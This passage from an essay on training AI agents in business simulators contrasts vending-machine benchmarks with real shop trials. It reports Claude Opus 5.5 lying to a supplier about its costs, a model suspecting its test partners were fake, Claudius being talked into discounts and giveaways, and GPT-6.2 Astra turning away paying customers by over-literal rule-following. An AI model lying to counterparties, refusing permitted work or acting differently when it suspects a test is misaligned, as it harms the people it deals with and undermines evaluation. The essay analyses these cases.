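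The customers, on the other hand, are only a formula, so they can stop buying but can't ask for a discount. GPT-4o gives every product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. In a simple version, a drink that sells ten a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5 would sell about six a day at $2.50, because a 25% price increase cuts sales by 37.5%. The formula then adjusts for the weather, season and day of the week.

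Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in money and goods over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but some runs went very badly. In one, the model mistakenly believed that its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet. Customers messaged the model, which Anthropic called Claudius, and talked it into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. During a spell of confusion, Claudius said it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer.

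Models had also lost track of reality in the simulation, so the confusion was partly predictable. But the simulated customers couldn't talk, so even a more precise sales formula would not have shown that customers would talk the shopkeeper out of its profits.

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and with better tools for research and record-keeping. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but people could still fool Claudius. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, one employee told Claudius, without any evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had voted for his preferred name. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that another employee, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how *Wall Street Journal* reporters,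 whom Anthropic had let test the system, manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

The AI chief executive was supposed to prevent bad deals by approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive granted requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it increased refunds and store credit. Anthropic notes that the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A simulated company in which one model plays all five approvers may have the same weakness. A sales pitch that benefits from one of the model's quirks could get past every approver, and a program trained there would learn little about persuading five different people.

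Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench and Anthropic's partner in the real shop, learned from real vending machines what its simulation lacked and improved it, as the evidential version of the objection would predict. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the model or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average balance of $15,515 after a simulated year. That is still far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

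The new suppliers may still be too easy to deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The simulated supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might do the same, but might also know the going rate or hear from a competitor that the customer lies. If the simulator leaves out these possibilities, a program trained in it could learn that lying to suppliers carries no risk.

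Andon Labs also ran games in which the three models operated machines at the same location and could undercut one another. Their average balances were between 12% and 27% lower than when each model ran a machine alone. Grok 4.7 earned more than Opus 5.5 when they ran machines separately, but finished slightly behind it when they competed. Andon Labs ran only four of these games, and sharing customers would reduce earnings even if no model reacted to the others. Still, results against a fixed formula evidently don't carry over directly to a market with rivals.

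A model may also notice that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity and a reference price. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also missed bulk discounts by placing small orders, bargained weakly, and came twelfth. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the poor result, but a model that treats its practice partners as fake may not learn how to treat real people.

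The newest live test shows how little a simulated ranking can reveal about how well models run real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business started with $1,000 and could not contact strangers to find customers. Claude Fable 5.2, which had done poorly in the simulation, made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mostly on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that led the simulated ranking in September, sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per business. It read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers. The businesses ran for only about three days, so their losses don't show what the models would earn in a year.

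All these results compare how models perform in simulated and real settings, but they don't test whether training in simulation helps. Anthropic didn't train Claudius to run a shop, in Vending-Bench or anywhere else, and the models, tools and tasks differed between the simulated and real tests. A model that had practised on thousands of simulated customers who pushed for discounts might have done much better in the office.

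### General knowledge and local facts

Claudius offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It also charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. Nobody could learn a local fact like that from books on retail.

An agent that wants something from an institution needs both general competence and local facts. General competence includes knowing how companies buy things, why finance directors dislike unexpected costs at the end of a quarter, and that an assistant often controls access to the boss. Language models can learn much of this from text. Local facts include this company's spending limit, who is on holiday this week, and which two directors no longer speak to each other. Some of these facts are in internal files, but most never reach a model's training text, and many will have changed before the next model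 is trained. The agent has to find them out by looking or asking.

A simulator used for practice doesn't have to contain the local facts if the agent can ask about them. Suppose that in 70% of companies like this one, the finance director makes the real decision, and in the other 30% the head of operations does. A pitch written for the person who decides succeeds 60% of the time, and a pitch written for the other person succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that always writes for the finance director succeeds 45% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1). If it first asks somebody who knows who decides, it succeeds 60% of the time.

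To learn to ask who makes the decision before pitching, the agent needs a simulator in which companies differ, employees react realistically to the question, and each possible decision-maker responds realistically to the pitch. The simulator doesn't need to include who decides in this particular company. A developer could generate thousands of imaginary companies with different hidden facts, and the agent would learn to ask by practicing on them. Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant learned in much this way to ask a simulated user about hidden details of photographs, and the habit carried over to real people.

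Project Vend supports the distinction, but also shows that access to local facts isn't enough. A customer told Claudius about the free Coke Zero, and it carried on as before. When an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its instructions also allowed it to ask Andon Labs' staff questions for free. In the second phase, Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, and this was one of the most effective changes. The instruction to check would suit almost any shop, but the prices and delivery times were specific to the product and the week.

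Asking has its own limits. If the answer about who decides is right only 80% of the time, an agent that follows it succeeds 50% of the time, just five percentage points more often than one that doesn't ask. Claudius's mistake about the vote shows the risk of accepting an answer without checking it. Some questions also reveal the asker's intentions. Any supplier may ask who approves large contracts, but one that asks which director is afraid of an audit will arouse suspicion. A manipulator would have to infer such things from what people let slip, and to practise that, it would need a simulator that accurately models how people reveal secrets.

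Employees can't always describe how their own company works, either. If asked how a contract gets approved, they may describe the official procedure in good faith and leave out the assistant's Thursday pile, because nobody thinks of it as part of the process. The agent would then have to watch several contracts go through, and it could learn only as fast as the company signs them.
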